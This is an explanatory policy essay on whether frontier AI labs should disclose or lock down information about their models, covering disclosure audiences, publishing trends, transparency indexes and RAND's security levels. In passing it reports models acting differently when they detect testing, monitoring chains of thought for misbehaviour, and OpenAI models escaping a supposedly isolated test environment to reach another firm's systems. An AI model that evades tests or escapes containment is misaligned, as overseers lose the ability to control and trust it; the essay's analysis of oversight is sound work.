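# Transparency or Lock-down: How Much AI Labs Should Reveal About What They Build

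## What information does an AI lab hold, and who could be told?

A few companies, called labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, known as frontier models. These labs include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab knows much about its models that nobody else does, from how it trained them to what went wrong when its own engineers used them. How much of this it should disclose is one of the main disputes in AI policy. In this debate, transparency means giving people outside a lab information about its models, research, safety practices or incidents. Lock-down means confining such information to a small, vetted group to prevent theft, copying or misuse.

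An AI lab makes many separate decisions about what to reveal, rather than setting one overall level of openness, because it holds many kinds of information and can share each kind with different people, at different times and in more or less detail.

### What each stage of the work produces

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into stages that overlap in practice. Developers start by collecting and cleaning training data, an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model when it makes mistakes. These strengths, called the model weights, are stored as a large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough computing power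 can run the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing, even for a leading system that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward the outputs they want. Many models also learn to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The unedited text of this reasoning is called the raw chain of thought, and labs usually hide it from users.

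A lab's researchers learn how to train better models, and much of what they learn stays unpublished. This unpublished know-how makes up the lab's algorithmic secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, includes network designs, methods of cleaning data at scale, post-training techniques and ways of running a finished model more cheaply. Some of this know-how takes tens of thousands of lines of code to write down, while some fits into a few sentences that an employee can memorise and take outside the lab.

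Labs also learn about their models by testing them. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially dangerous abilities such as breaking into computers. Other tests produce safety findings, such as that a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, or that users can get it to comply with requests it had refused. Labs publish some of these results in a system card, the developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. A lab may also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

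Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, often before release or without any release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes models that write code, generate training data, run evaluations and do AI research inside the lab. The lab therefore has information that matters for safety, including whether models run without human steering for seconds or for days, what share of the changes to its training code a human expert reviews, and which incidents have occurred. After releasing a model to customers, the lab also receives reports of misuse and of failures in use.

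A lab also has to keep its security measures secret, along with plans such as the date of its next big training run. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage adds customers' data and identities, and points out that people move between companies all the time and bring secrets with them.

Information in any of these categories can be a warning sign or an information hazard. A warning sign is a test result, incident or trend suggesting that an AI system is more dangerous than people had assumed. An information hazard is true information whose spread could cause harm. Some findings are both, which makes them awkward to handle.

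### Audiences, timing and detail

The narrowest audience is the lab's own staff, and a lab can restrict a project further to a few teams. The next narrowest is outside evaluators, organisations independent of the developer that test its models or review its practices. An embedded evaluator works inside the lab with access like an employee's, and can find things the lab has missed. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of the evaluation group METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Most outside assessors, including academic researchers, have far less access. They typically get black-box access, which lets them question a model and read its answers but not look inside it.

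Rival labs are also an audience, and they could adopt a lab's safety methods or exploit its secrets. The home government can regulate a lab and help defend it, but may also want its technology for its own purposes. Some foreign governments would steal a model if they could, but the UK government's AI Security Institute has tested American models before their release, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that developers fixed problems it found. The public is the widest audience, and anything a lab tells the public is also available to rivals, spies and criminals.

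A lab can also choose whether to report a result immediately, at the model's release, or after somebody has fixed any problem it reveals. Charnock and colleagues propose reports on internal deployment every 90 days, or sooner if the lab's use of its models changes significantly, since reports tied to product launches would miss models and uses that never lead to a launch. They also suggest that a lab could tell auditors and regulators early how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay.

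Different readers can also receive different amounts of detail. Redaction, the removal of confidential passages, lets people read a report without seeing everything in it. Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders would read a summary or a redacted version. They doubt that publishing alone could ever create justified trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

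Counting only the categories above, there are nine kinds of information (weights, algorithmic secrets, training data, raw chains of thought, capability evaluations, safety findings, incidents, security measures and plans) and seven audiences. That makes 63 pairs, each with its own timing and level of detail. A lab can be very open about some and closed about the rest without contradicting itself. Charnock and colleagues think labs could settle most of the conflicts by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties. That seems right for a lab with good practices, but a lab with bad ones has a reason to say little even in confidence. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality will not stop a regulator from finding a practice inadequate, and that outsiders without access can hardly verify a report's contents.

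### Who gains from what

The case for sharing each kind of information depends on how useful it is to someone overseeing the lab, and to someone who would steal from the lab, compete with it or attack it. Nobody has measured this, so any ranking of these kinds of information is a judgement.

| Information | Value to an overseer | Value to a thief, rival or attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Low as a file; tests need access to the model, seldom a copy | Very high: immediate use of the model, without its safeguards |
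| Capability evaluation results | High: they show what the model can do and how fast abilities grow | Low to medium: they show what is possible and what is worth stealing |
| Safety findings and incidents | High | Low in general terms; high for a working way around a safeguard |
| Algorithmic secrets | Medium: they help to explain and predict jumps in ability | High for anyone with the chips and engineers to use them |
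| Raw chains of thought | High: they can expose misbehaviour that final answers conceal | High: they are training material for a copy |
| Training data | Medium: copyright, privacy, dangerous content | Medium to high for a rival |
| Security measures | Medium to high | High for an attacker |
| Plans and internal use | High for use, lower for business plans | Medium: they reveal strategy |

There is little reason to give an overseer a model's weights, because the overseer can examine the model's internals on the lab's own machines, and there is a strong reason to protect the weights from theft. For evaluation results, the reasons to share usually outweigh the reasons to withhold.

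It is harder to say who could be told about algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who took these methods, rather than one model's weights, could apply them to every later model, provided that the thief also had the data, chips and engineers. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Having it early would not have provided a usable model, but it would have given a lasting advantage in building them. An overseer also has some use for this knowledge, because a new training method may mean that a jump in ability is coming or that old safety tests no longer fit. The RAND report calls it "highly contested" whether society gains from spreading such insights, and takes no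 side.

Raw chains of thought are contested for a different reason, because they are highly useful both to people checking a model for misbehaviour and to rivals trying to copy its abilities. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. But a rival can also use it for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, and written-out reasoning is especially useful for this. According to *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), tens of thousands of reasoning traces can be enough to give the weaker model comparable reasoning ability. Bengio and colleagues mention successful cases with as few as 1,000 examples.

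Rivals evidently want the text that a lab's models produce. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese labs of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Anthropic is an interested party, and the attribution to particular labs is its own.

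A lab may have several motives for hiding chains of thought from users. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that a model's reasoning is only worth monitoring if the lab does not train it to look acceptable, and that the company did not want to show users the resulting unpolished text. It also cites competitive advantage. None of these reasons would prevent a lab from showing the raw text to an outside evaluator under confidentiality.

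### An example: a model that finds software flaws

Suppose a lab tests an unreleased model and learns that the model can find serious flaws in widely used software. The lab now holds a test score, a method and the flaws. Anthropic was in this position in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 did so twice in several hundred attempts. Staff can use such a number to decide on tighter security or a slower release. The home government can warn hospitals and power companies, and the public can patch their software faster. Academic researchers can plot the trend. Outside evaluators can do little with the number alone except ask how the lab arrived at it. A rival learns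 that the ability is within reach. A hostile government learns which model to steal and has reason to hurry, because, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out, a thief who wants to be at the leading edge has to take a model before its release.

Evaluators who know the method can repeat the test, and academics can run it on public models. Rival labs can check their own systems for the same ability before releasing them. Criminals and foreign intelligence services can use the method for attacks if they have a comparable model. Carlini and colleagues published theirs in outline. They placed the model in an isolated environment with a program's source code, asked it in a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability, assigned each copy a different file, and had a final copy check the reports. A competent attacker would probably have thought of this unaided, so keeping the method secret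 would have given little protection. The model was harder to obtain, since Anthropic restricted it to selected companies and open-source developers. In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) separately described how to measure this ability.

The maintainers of the affected software most need to know about the flaws, but they are not on the usual list of audiences. An attacker could use an unpatched flaw the day they learned of it. A government could use it to protect its networks or keep it for spying. Rival labs would learn almost nothing about building models, and most of the public can do nothing until a patch exists. Evaluators and academics need at most a sample to check that the score is real.

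Over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the withheld documents. A hash does not reveal the document, but once the document is released, anyone can check that it is the one the lab held when it published the hash. The researchers promised to release each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to those affected.

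### The two stances

The case for transparency is that people exposed to an AI model's risks cannot judge those risks without information from the lab. The lab is under commercial pressure to release the model, which gives it reasons to discount a warning sign. If it keeps the warning sign to itself, nobody else can prepare, object or catch the mistake. On this view, a lab should disclose by default and justify each exception. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, sets out a moderate version under the motto "trust but verify", in which developers publish information about their systems, the law protects whistleblowers, and third parties test what companies claim.

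Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues forcefully for lock-down because of the risk of theft. A hostile state that copied a model's weights would gain the results of years of work at once and could ignore every safeguard the lab had built. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one or two years over such rivals to leave reasonable time for making very powerful AI safe, and a lead of one or two months to leave none, so a leak would endanger safety as well as national advantage. He thinks algorithmic secrets need protection sooner than weights do, because labs are already discovering the methods that future systems will depend on. He considers this feasible because perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough, and the lab can vet them, separate them from other staff and monitor them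 closely.

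## How did the leading labs come to publish less?

OpenAI once published most of its research, and Google DeepMind built its reputation on work it shared with other scientists. Both now withhold much of what they know about building frontier models, partly for safety, since published know-how can help careless or malicious people, and partly for commercial reasons, since it can help competitors. Both are often reasons to withhold the same information, so a lab's own explanation seldom shows how much each one mattered.

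### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company that would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. The founders thought the company could focus on benefiting humanity because it did not need to earn a financial return.

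The leading labs did not promise to publish everything forever. In an early mission statement, written when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but expected to need formal processes for secrecy in the long term. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter does not give competition as a reason to publish less, but it does mention that OpenAI would need "substantial resources", which the company soon began to seek. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, in return for a share of future profits.

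In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages while watching for misuse, found no strong evidence of any, and published the full weights in November. From the start, it had described the model's size, its design and how it gathered the training text. Safety explains this episode better than commerce does, because OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 to protect and withheld the full model only until the danger looked smaller.

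OpenAI did nearly the reverse with GPT-4. Customers could use the model, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld its size, hardware, training compute (the amount of computation used in training), dataset construction and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The report discloses little about how the model works beyond the general type of network, the use of public and licensed data, and the use of human feedback in training. One chart plots the model's error against training compute, with the axis scaled so that GPT-4's own compute equals 1. The chart shows how well OpenAI predicted GPT-4's error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, without revealing how much compute GPT-4 used.

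OpenAI also published a system card on risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks. It planned to give further technical details to third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. As OpenAI had predicted in its Charter, it was publishing less about methods and more about risks, but it now openly gave competition as a reason.

The safety reason for withholding details of how GPT-4 was built is indirect. Knowing how many connections the model has would help another company build something similar, rather than help a criminal misuse it. That is a safety problem if the other company is less careful or if the competition leaves everyone less time for caution. The commercial reason is more direct. OpenAI would have had grounds to withhold these details even if it had no safety concerns, though that does not make its safety reason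 insincere.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2025

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that its competitor OpenAI later used for GPT-4. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a *Financial Times* report in which a current DeepMind researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

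The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's edge in AI. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

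The commercial motive is much plainer here than in the GPT-4 report. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to the researchers, the company held back work in which Google's models compared poorly, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. It is hard to think of a safety reason for hiding an unflattering comparison. Users may need to know a model's weaknesses, so a rule that protects commercial interests can also suppress safety findings. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community.

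The restrictions may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the data company Zeki, which found that DeepMind hired about twelve people into research and advanced-engineering jobs for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have weakened the lab's appeal. Staff also mentioned better pay elsewhere, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Of those who left in the past year, 39% went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which disclose less than Google about how they build their models, so a wish to publish can hardly have been the main reason for most of those moves.

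OpenAI meanwhile restricted what its own employees could learn about its projects. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), again drawing on the *Financial Times*, describes "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project may see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI used tenting when it developed o1 in 2024. The company also introduced fingerprint scans, blocked internet connections by default and took some systems offline altogether. One person said employees at first had either "everything or nothing", though the company later gave more people access to the parts they needed.

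The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports the company's explanation that the measures were part of a broader investment in security, not a response to any particular incident. SiliconANGLE reports that the effort sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling ChatGPT's answers. Tenting would not have prevented this, because anyone with an account can collect those answers. It protects algorithmic secrets, which matter to both commercial rivals and foreign intelligence services.

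### What the Transparency Index shows

These episodes could be exceptions. The best measure of the broader trend is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people build other products on. As Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers choose one flagship model per company and ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what the company discloses. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 cover its use and effects after release.

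Two researchers score each answer separately and then settle any disagreements, which arose on about a tenth of the answers in 2025. The company can then object or supply more information, and its points are added up to give a score out of 100. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the scorecard for GPT-4, gives OpenAI zero for disclosure of the size of its training data, citing the sentence in which the company declined to describe how it built the model.

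| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Who collected the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers, from public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies, in reports to the researchers |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven of the companies; the researchers for the other six |

The averages are hard to compare from year to year because the researchers changed their methods. In 2024 they began asking companies for reports, and companies published new information on about 17 questions each, on average. Openness increased, but much of the gain came from the request itself. In 2025 the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several of the others stricter.

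Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also added four companies. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49 rather than 41.

Some of the decline is still real. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, but in 2025 it did not. Companies also became less willing to take part. Of those the researchers contacted, 74% submitted reports in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. Because so many questions were new, the smaller changes mean little. The evidence suggests that the improvement of 2024 did not last, but it does not show that the industry became a third less open in a year.

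The Index is more reliable on which subjects companies avoid. On average, they earned 15% of the available points for describing the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, 25% for data on how people use the model, and 26% for computing power. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed what their models cost or how much computation the final training run took. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its tests, which matters because a model that has seen the answers may do well for that reason alone. Companies were much more open about their terms of use and release process.

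The labs were also more willing to describe what a model can do than what might go wrong. Twelve of the thirteen labs published tests of their model's abilities at release, while four published tests of its risks. Wan and colleagues point out that good test results help to sell a model, whereas reporting a risk may invite lawsuits. They attribute the labs' silence about training data partly to copyright litigation, and their silence about computing power to competition.

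IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends largely on what a company chooses. That is only partly true, because IBM's disclosures were worth much less to a competitor than OpenAI's would have been. IBM's model cost about $10 million to build, whereas a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions. Wan and colleagues also observe that developers disclose least about the models thought to have used the most computing power.

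Security is a weaker reason for publishing less than it might seem. Eight of the thirteen companies described how they protect their model's weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. The researchers think a description at this level of detail does little or no harm to security.

Even when a company publishes a model's weights, people can run the model and study its behaviour while knowing little about how the company made it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their models and still averaged only 30 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models with downloadable weights and found none that came with the full recipe for its training data.

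### The gap between internal and public models

The Index scores models that companies have released, but outsiders often cannot use the labs' best models. In August 2025, just after OpenAI launched GPT-5, AI Frontiers reported that the company already had another model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's leading mathematics competition for school students, and did not plan to release it for months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, guessed in 2025 that internal models were three to nine months ahead of public ones. He could only guess because outsiders seldom know when a lab began using a model.

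Part of this delay is good practice, since a lab needs time to test a model and fix its faults. But a lab also has a commercial reason to wait, because selling access to a model that can do the work of engineers and researchers gives competitors the same help. AI Frontiers expected this incentive to grow as models improved, and thought labs might never release some of their most important systems.

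By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, for safety reasons. Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release* summarises a November report by the news outlet Axios, which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies. Many employees believed that their companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release safely, and some insiders wanted training to stop.

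The public had already heard of some of these models through their results. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the help of an unreleased Claude model. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. These results show that a lab can use a model for very important work before outsiders can examine the model, although they don't show how many months ahead the models were.

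Some models are available only to a few outsiders. Anthropic's flaw-finding model Mythos began this way in April 2026. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that by 12 June the US government had barred the company from releasing it to foreigners, on national security grounds, and that it lifted the ban on 30 June. In November OpenAI restricted its own cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). The gap between the models labs have built and the models a person can use therefore depends on who that person is, and sometimes on their nationality.

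Holding a model back for safety can cost a lab a great deal in sales. But the lab can still use the model for its own research, which may give it an advantage over competitors. Anthropic's spokesperson made a related point to Axios, that a model can still be dangerous when only its developer uses it. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might delay releases or hold models back even at a cost to itself.

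### More reporting on risks and internal use

While labs were disclosing less about how they build models, they began to publish more about risks. The GPT-4 system card had about 60 pages, and the one Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 had about 120. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. OpenAI also started a blog for its safety researchers and promised in the opening post, *Hello World*, to share early or narrow findings that it would not otherwise have published.

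This is roughly the division OpenAI had predicted in 2018, but an overseer may not learn more of what they want to know from longer reports. Companies began most of this reporting voluntarily, and although laws now require some of it, each company decides which tests to describe and how fully. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, grades nine AI companies on safety in six categories, including information sharing. In its July 2026 report, according to NDTV, no company received an A in any category, and the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The graders used public data and information from the companies, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey.

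In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed how much of its research its own models do, which labs had usually kept to themselves. According to Scripps News, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing in February. By Anthropic's definition, Claude leads a task if it takes a general instruction through to a finished result while a human mainly reviews and approves the work. Claude plays some part in 90% of the company's research and development. About 30,000 AI agents, copies of a model that work on tasks with some independence, do research and engineering there at any given time. Anthropic devotes 6% to 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task.

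These figures are useful for judging how soon AI might speed up its own development. The increase from near zero to 26% in about seven months is also a warning sign. Anthropic presented it as a reason for more scrutiny, writing that models which accelerate their own development could become harder for people to understand or control. The company had no legal obligation to publish the number, and investors might have seen it as either a risk or evidence of a lead over competitors.

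The 26% is still Anthropic's own measurement. It depends on how the company divides research into tasks, how it weighs small tasks against large ones, and when it decides that a person has only reviewed the work. Another lab could report a very different share for the same way of working. Anthropic also planned to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems similar to what its own risk teams have, which might let them check such figures.

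OpenAI published a transparency report in the same week. It disclosed six incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, and described a voluntary procedure for reporting more of them. But it did not measure how much of its research was done by AI, so outsiders could not tell from the two reports whether OpenAI had automated more or less of its research than Anthropic.

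## What does locking down protect, and how well does it work?

Anthropic's figure of 26% also gives an idea of what a thief would gain. Someone who copied the weights of a model that can carry a research task from instruction to result would have the equivalent of a large staff of AI researchers, provided they had the chips to run it. In 2024 Situational Awareness described this as the most worrying theft, because a hostile state that had been far behind could use the stolen model to improve AI and erase the other side's lead.

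### The argument for securing the labs

Aschenbrenner measured the value of secrets in computing power. He estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year, so several years of such methods could be worth as much to a rival as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. The US government was already restricting chip exports to China, which he thought raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. He saw little sense in accepting the drawbacks of that policy while equally valuable methods leaked out at parties and through poorly protected office software.

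His main historical example comes from nuclear physics. In autumn 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it would probably work for sustaining a chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong and had no published figure to check it against. The German project turned to heavy water instead, which in Aschenbrenner's telling doomed it. Withholding this one result may have had an enormous effect, but only because Bothe made a mistake.

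Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that security slows research. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown alone falls behind its competitors, so no lab volunteers. If every American lab accepts it, the country keeps 90% of its speed and the results of its research, which he thinks is clearly better than full speed with everything stolen. The 10% is only an illustration, though, and nobody has measured the real slowdown. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that security good enough to stop a state would slow research a lot, including research on safety. Accepting a slowdown also looks less worthwhile if the secrets leak anyway, or if rivals discover the same methods independently.

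He doubts that companies could manage this alone. A government can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison, and draw on its agencies' knowledge of how foreign intelligence services operate. One security expert told him that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority.

Critics have mostly attacked the assumptions around this case. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned the forecast that AI would match people at complex knowledge work by 2027. That objection concerns how soon a lab needs strong security, and it is weaker now that models do much of the labs' own research. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous contest Aschenbrenner fears more likely.

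### RAND's five levels

Aschenbrenner called RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) the best public guide to what such security would take. The report drew on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and the labs. It sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class of attacker that each should stop.

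| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Login with more than a password; standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Fewer people with access to the weights, and only through restricted software |
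| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Limits built into the hardware on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except in production use; eight independent layers |

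Each level includes the measures of those below it. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so excellent software security does not help if someone can walk out with a disk. The claims of protection also become more tentative at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while one could only "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system would stop most top-priority state operations.

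The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most in practice. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop. A lab at SL3 is therefore exposed to attacks that are routine for those states, even if none of them singles it out.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some believed that the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some wanted to cut authorised access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about untested defences. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

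### Where the labs stand

Google DeepMind admitted in its 2024 safety framework that it was at level 0 on its own scale, according to Situational Awareness. In 2025, Google described the security of Gemini 2.5 as aligned with RAND's SL2 in the model's documentation, according to AI Frontiers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. If these assessments are right, security has improved considerably in two years but would still not stop a well-resourced state. Outsiders cannot confirm the assessments, because labs say little about which level they have reached.

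The labs' own scales add some confusion. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL) cover misuse as well as theft, and their numbers do not match RAND's. Anthropic has applied its ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025, but that does not by itself put it at SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared the labs' earlier plans and treated the ASL-4 security standard as similar to SL5. It found that Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights against states, but expressed doubt that it would manage this in time.

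In February 2026 Anthropic changed that plan with a new version of its safety policy. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the announcement that the strongest protections might be impossible without collective action, and quoted RAND's verdict on SL5. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that SL4 is now a recommendation for the whole industry. The same recommendations call for protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put stronger ones in place before its models needed them. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a company which thinks the industry needs the recommended measures should try very hard to meet them itself.

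Progress is slow partly for commercial reasons. AI Frontiers argues that SL5 would be too expensive for any single company, and that isolated networks would slow development and put off staff used to an open culture. Some security work, such as fixing free software that every lab uses, also benefits competitors who paid nothing for it. Part of the industry is trying to share the work. A speaker in the talk *Security* describes a task force of about 40 people that wants to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now exists.

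Labs have found that their security must contain their own models as well as keep out thieves. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, describe how in July several OpenAI models left a test environment that the company had believed was isolated and reached the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as one reason for strengthening containment. An isolated environment that a model can leave may not keep out a skilled attacker either.

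### Why a file is easier to guard than an idea

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a lab can make them slow to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. This limit does little to protect a training method, which an employee could write down in a short document or simply remember. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte weight file would take about 11.6 days to copy out, while a 10-kilobyte description of a method, about 1,600 words, would take a hundredth of a second. With a limit ten times stricter, the weights would take almost four months and the description a tenth of a second.

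A limit like this only slows theft, so it does little good unless someone is watching the traffic. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether it was an extremely useful protection that would hardly affect legitimate work, or ineffective and very harmful to that work. Which view is right probably depends on what the machines are for. One megabyte a second is roughly 170,000 words of text every second, which is plenty for a research team, but a service with hundreds of millions of users needs far more, spread over many data centres that each hold a copy of the weights.

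Weights are also easier to protect than training methods because most people who use a model need only its answers, so a lab can put restricted software between them and the weights. Researchers, however, have to understand a training method to improve it. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, such methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a lab cannot move all of these onto a guarded server.

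They list 44 ways to obtain a lab's methods. Six are specific to ideas, including learning from former employees and drawing information out of someone in conversation. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about human sources, such as staff who give something away in casual talk or a conference presentation. AI coding assistants have also created a new kind of internal leak, because an assistant that can read all of a lab's code may reveal one team's secrets to another.

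Being valuable doesn't make an idea harder to leak. The transformer was among the most important ideas in AI, and according to the experts it was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it, as OpenAI did with its tents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels for this too, matched to the same five classes of attacker. At the second level, teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it. The third has formal compartments with lists of who may enter, and the RAND researchers think an ordinary company could probably still operate this way, though with some friction. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and the lab restricts foreign travel, requires staff to report certain relationships and reviews their social media posts. At the fifth, nobody works in more than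 one of the most sensitive compartments, all work on the protected methods happens at approved sites, and some staff may have to live there.

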